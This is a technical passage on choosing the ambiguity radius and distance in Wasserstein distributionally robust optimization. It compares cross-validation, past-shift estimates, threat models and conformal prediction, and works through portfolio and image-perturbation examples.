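A sample from P contains no information about how an attacker will behave or how next year's data will differ, so any method of choosing a radius to protect against either adds an assumption.

**Cross-validation** picks the radius that performs best on held-out data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists it with profile inference and the bootstrap as alternatives to radii from concentration inequalities, which can be too conservative. Holding out a random part of the sample assumes that future data will come from P. This can find a good radius for sampling error, but the held-out score doesn't measure protection against an attack that the held-out data don't contain. Holding out whole hospitals or years is better suited to a shift, and assumes that the next hospital or year will differ from the others about as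 much as they differ from each other. The best score is also slightly optimistic, so a guarantee needs new data that weren't used to choose the radius.

**Estimating the radius from past shifts** means measuring the distance between earlier data sets and assuming that the next shift will be no larger. With images, the measured distance can be large even when nothing has shifted. Two sets of 50,000 noise images from the same distribution are at least 0.49 apart in Wasserstein distance, and their KL divergence is infinite because they have no image in common. The method works better for a few summary quantities, such as class proportions. If two equally common classes changed to 60% and 40% in the past, the KL divergence between the old and new proportions is 0.02, which could serve as the radius of a ball over class proportions. This ball gives no protection against changes within a class.

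**A stated threat model** sets the radius by an argument about what an attacker would do. For images, the argument might be that larger changes would be visible. The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within the radius and uses the kind of change that the distance measures. More training data cannot confirm or refute these assumptions.

A method that gives a guarantee for a single quantity, such as conformal prediction, may also suggest a radius. Conformal prediction sets a threshold that a new value will stay below with a chosen probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) converts the method's finite-sample correction into a radius and recommends that radius as a starting point, but warns that the resulting ball may not contain P.

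An engineer who can't justify a single radius can report the worst case as a function of the radius. This takes little computation with the penalised form, because solving the penalised problem once, at a single λ, gives the upper bound λρ + G(θ, λ) at every budget ρ. Users can then find the largest shift for which they would accept the bound.

### When the distance matters more than the radius

A poor choice of distance can make the radius irrelevant. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) gives an example in which an investor divides their money among several assets without borrowing or short selling, so the shares are non-negative and sum to 1. With an order-1 Wasserstein ball, robustness adds a penalty proportional to the radius r times the dual norm of the shares. If the distance between two sets of returns is the largest difference for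 any one asset, the dual norm is the sum of the shares, which is always 1. Every portfolio then gets the same penalty, so the investor chooses the same portfolio at every radius.

With Euclidean distance, the penalty favours diversification. Suppose there are four assets and the loss is the negative of the return. A portfolio with everything in one asset has a penalty of r, while a portfolio with equal shares of all four has a penalty of r/2. If the single asset has an expected return of 5% and the equal portfolio 4%, the equal portfolio has the better worst case once r exceeds 0.02. With the other distance, no radius changes the ranking.

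Two common distances between images are the largest change to any pixel value and the Euclidean distance, and no choice of radius makes a ball in one match a ball in the other. An attack that changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 has a Euclidean size of 1.74. A Euclidean ball large enough to include it also allows the attacker to change three pixel values from 0 to 1, which a limit of 8/255 per value forbids. Both distances can also treat a small displacement as a large change. Shifting a picture of one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel changes every value between 0 and 1, so a ball in either distance that includes the shifted picture includes every possible picture. Protecting against small displacements requires a distance that treats them as small changes.
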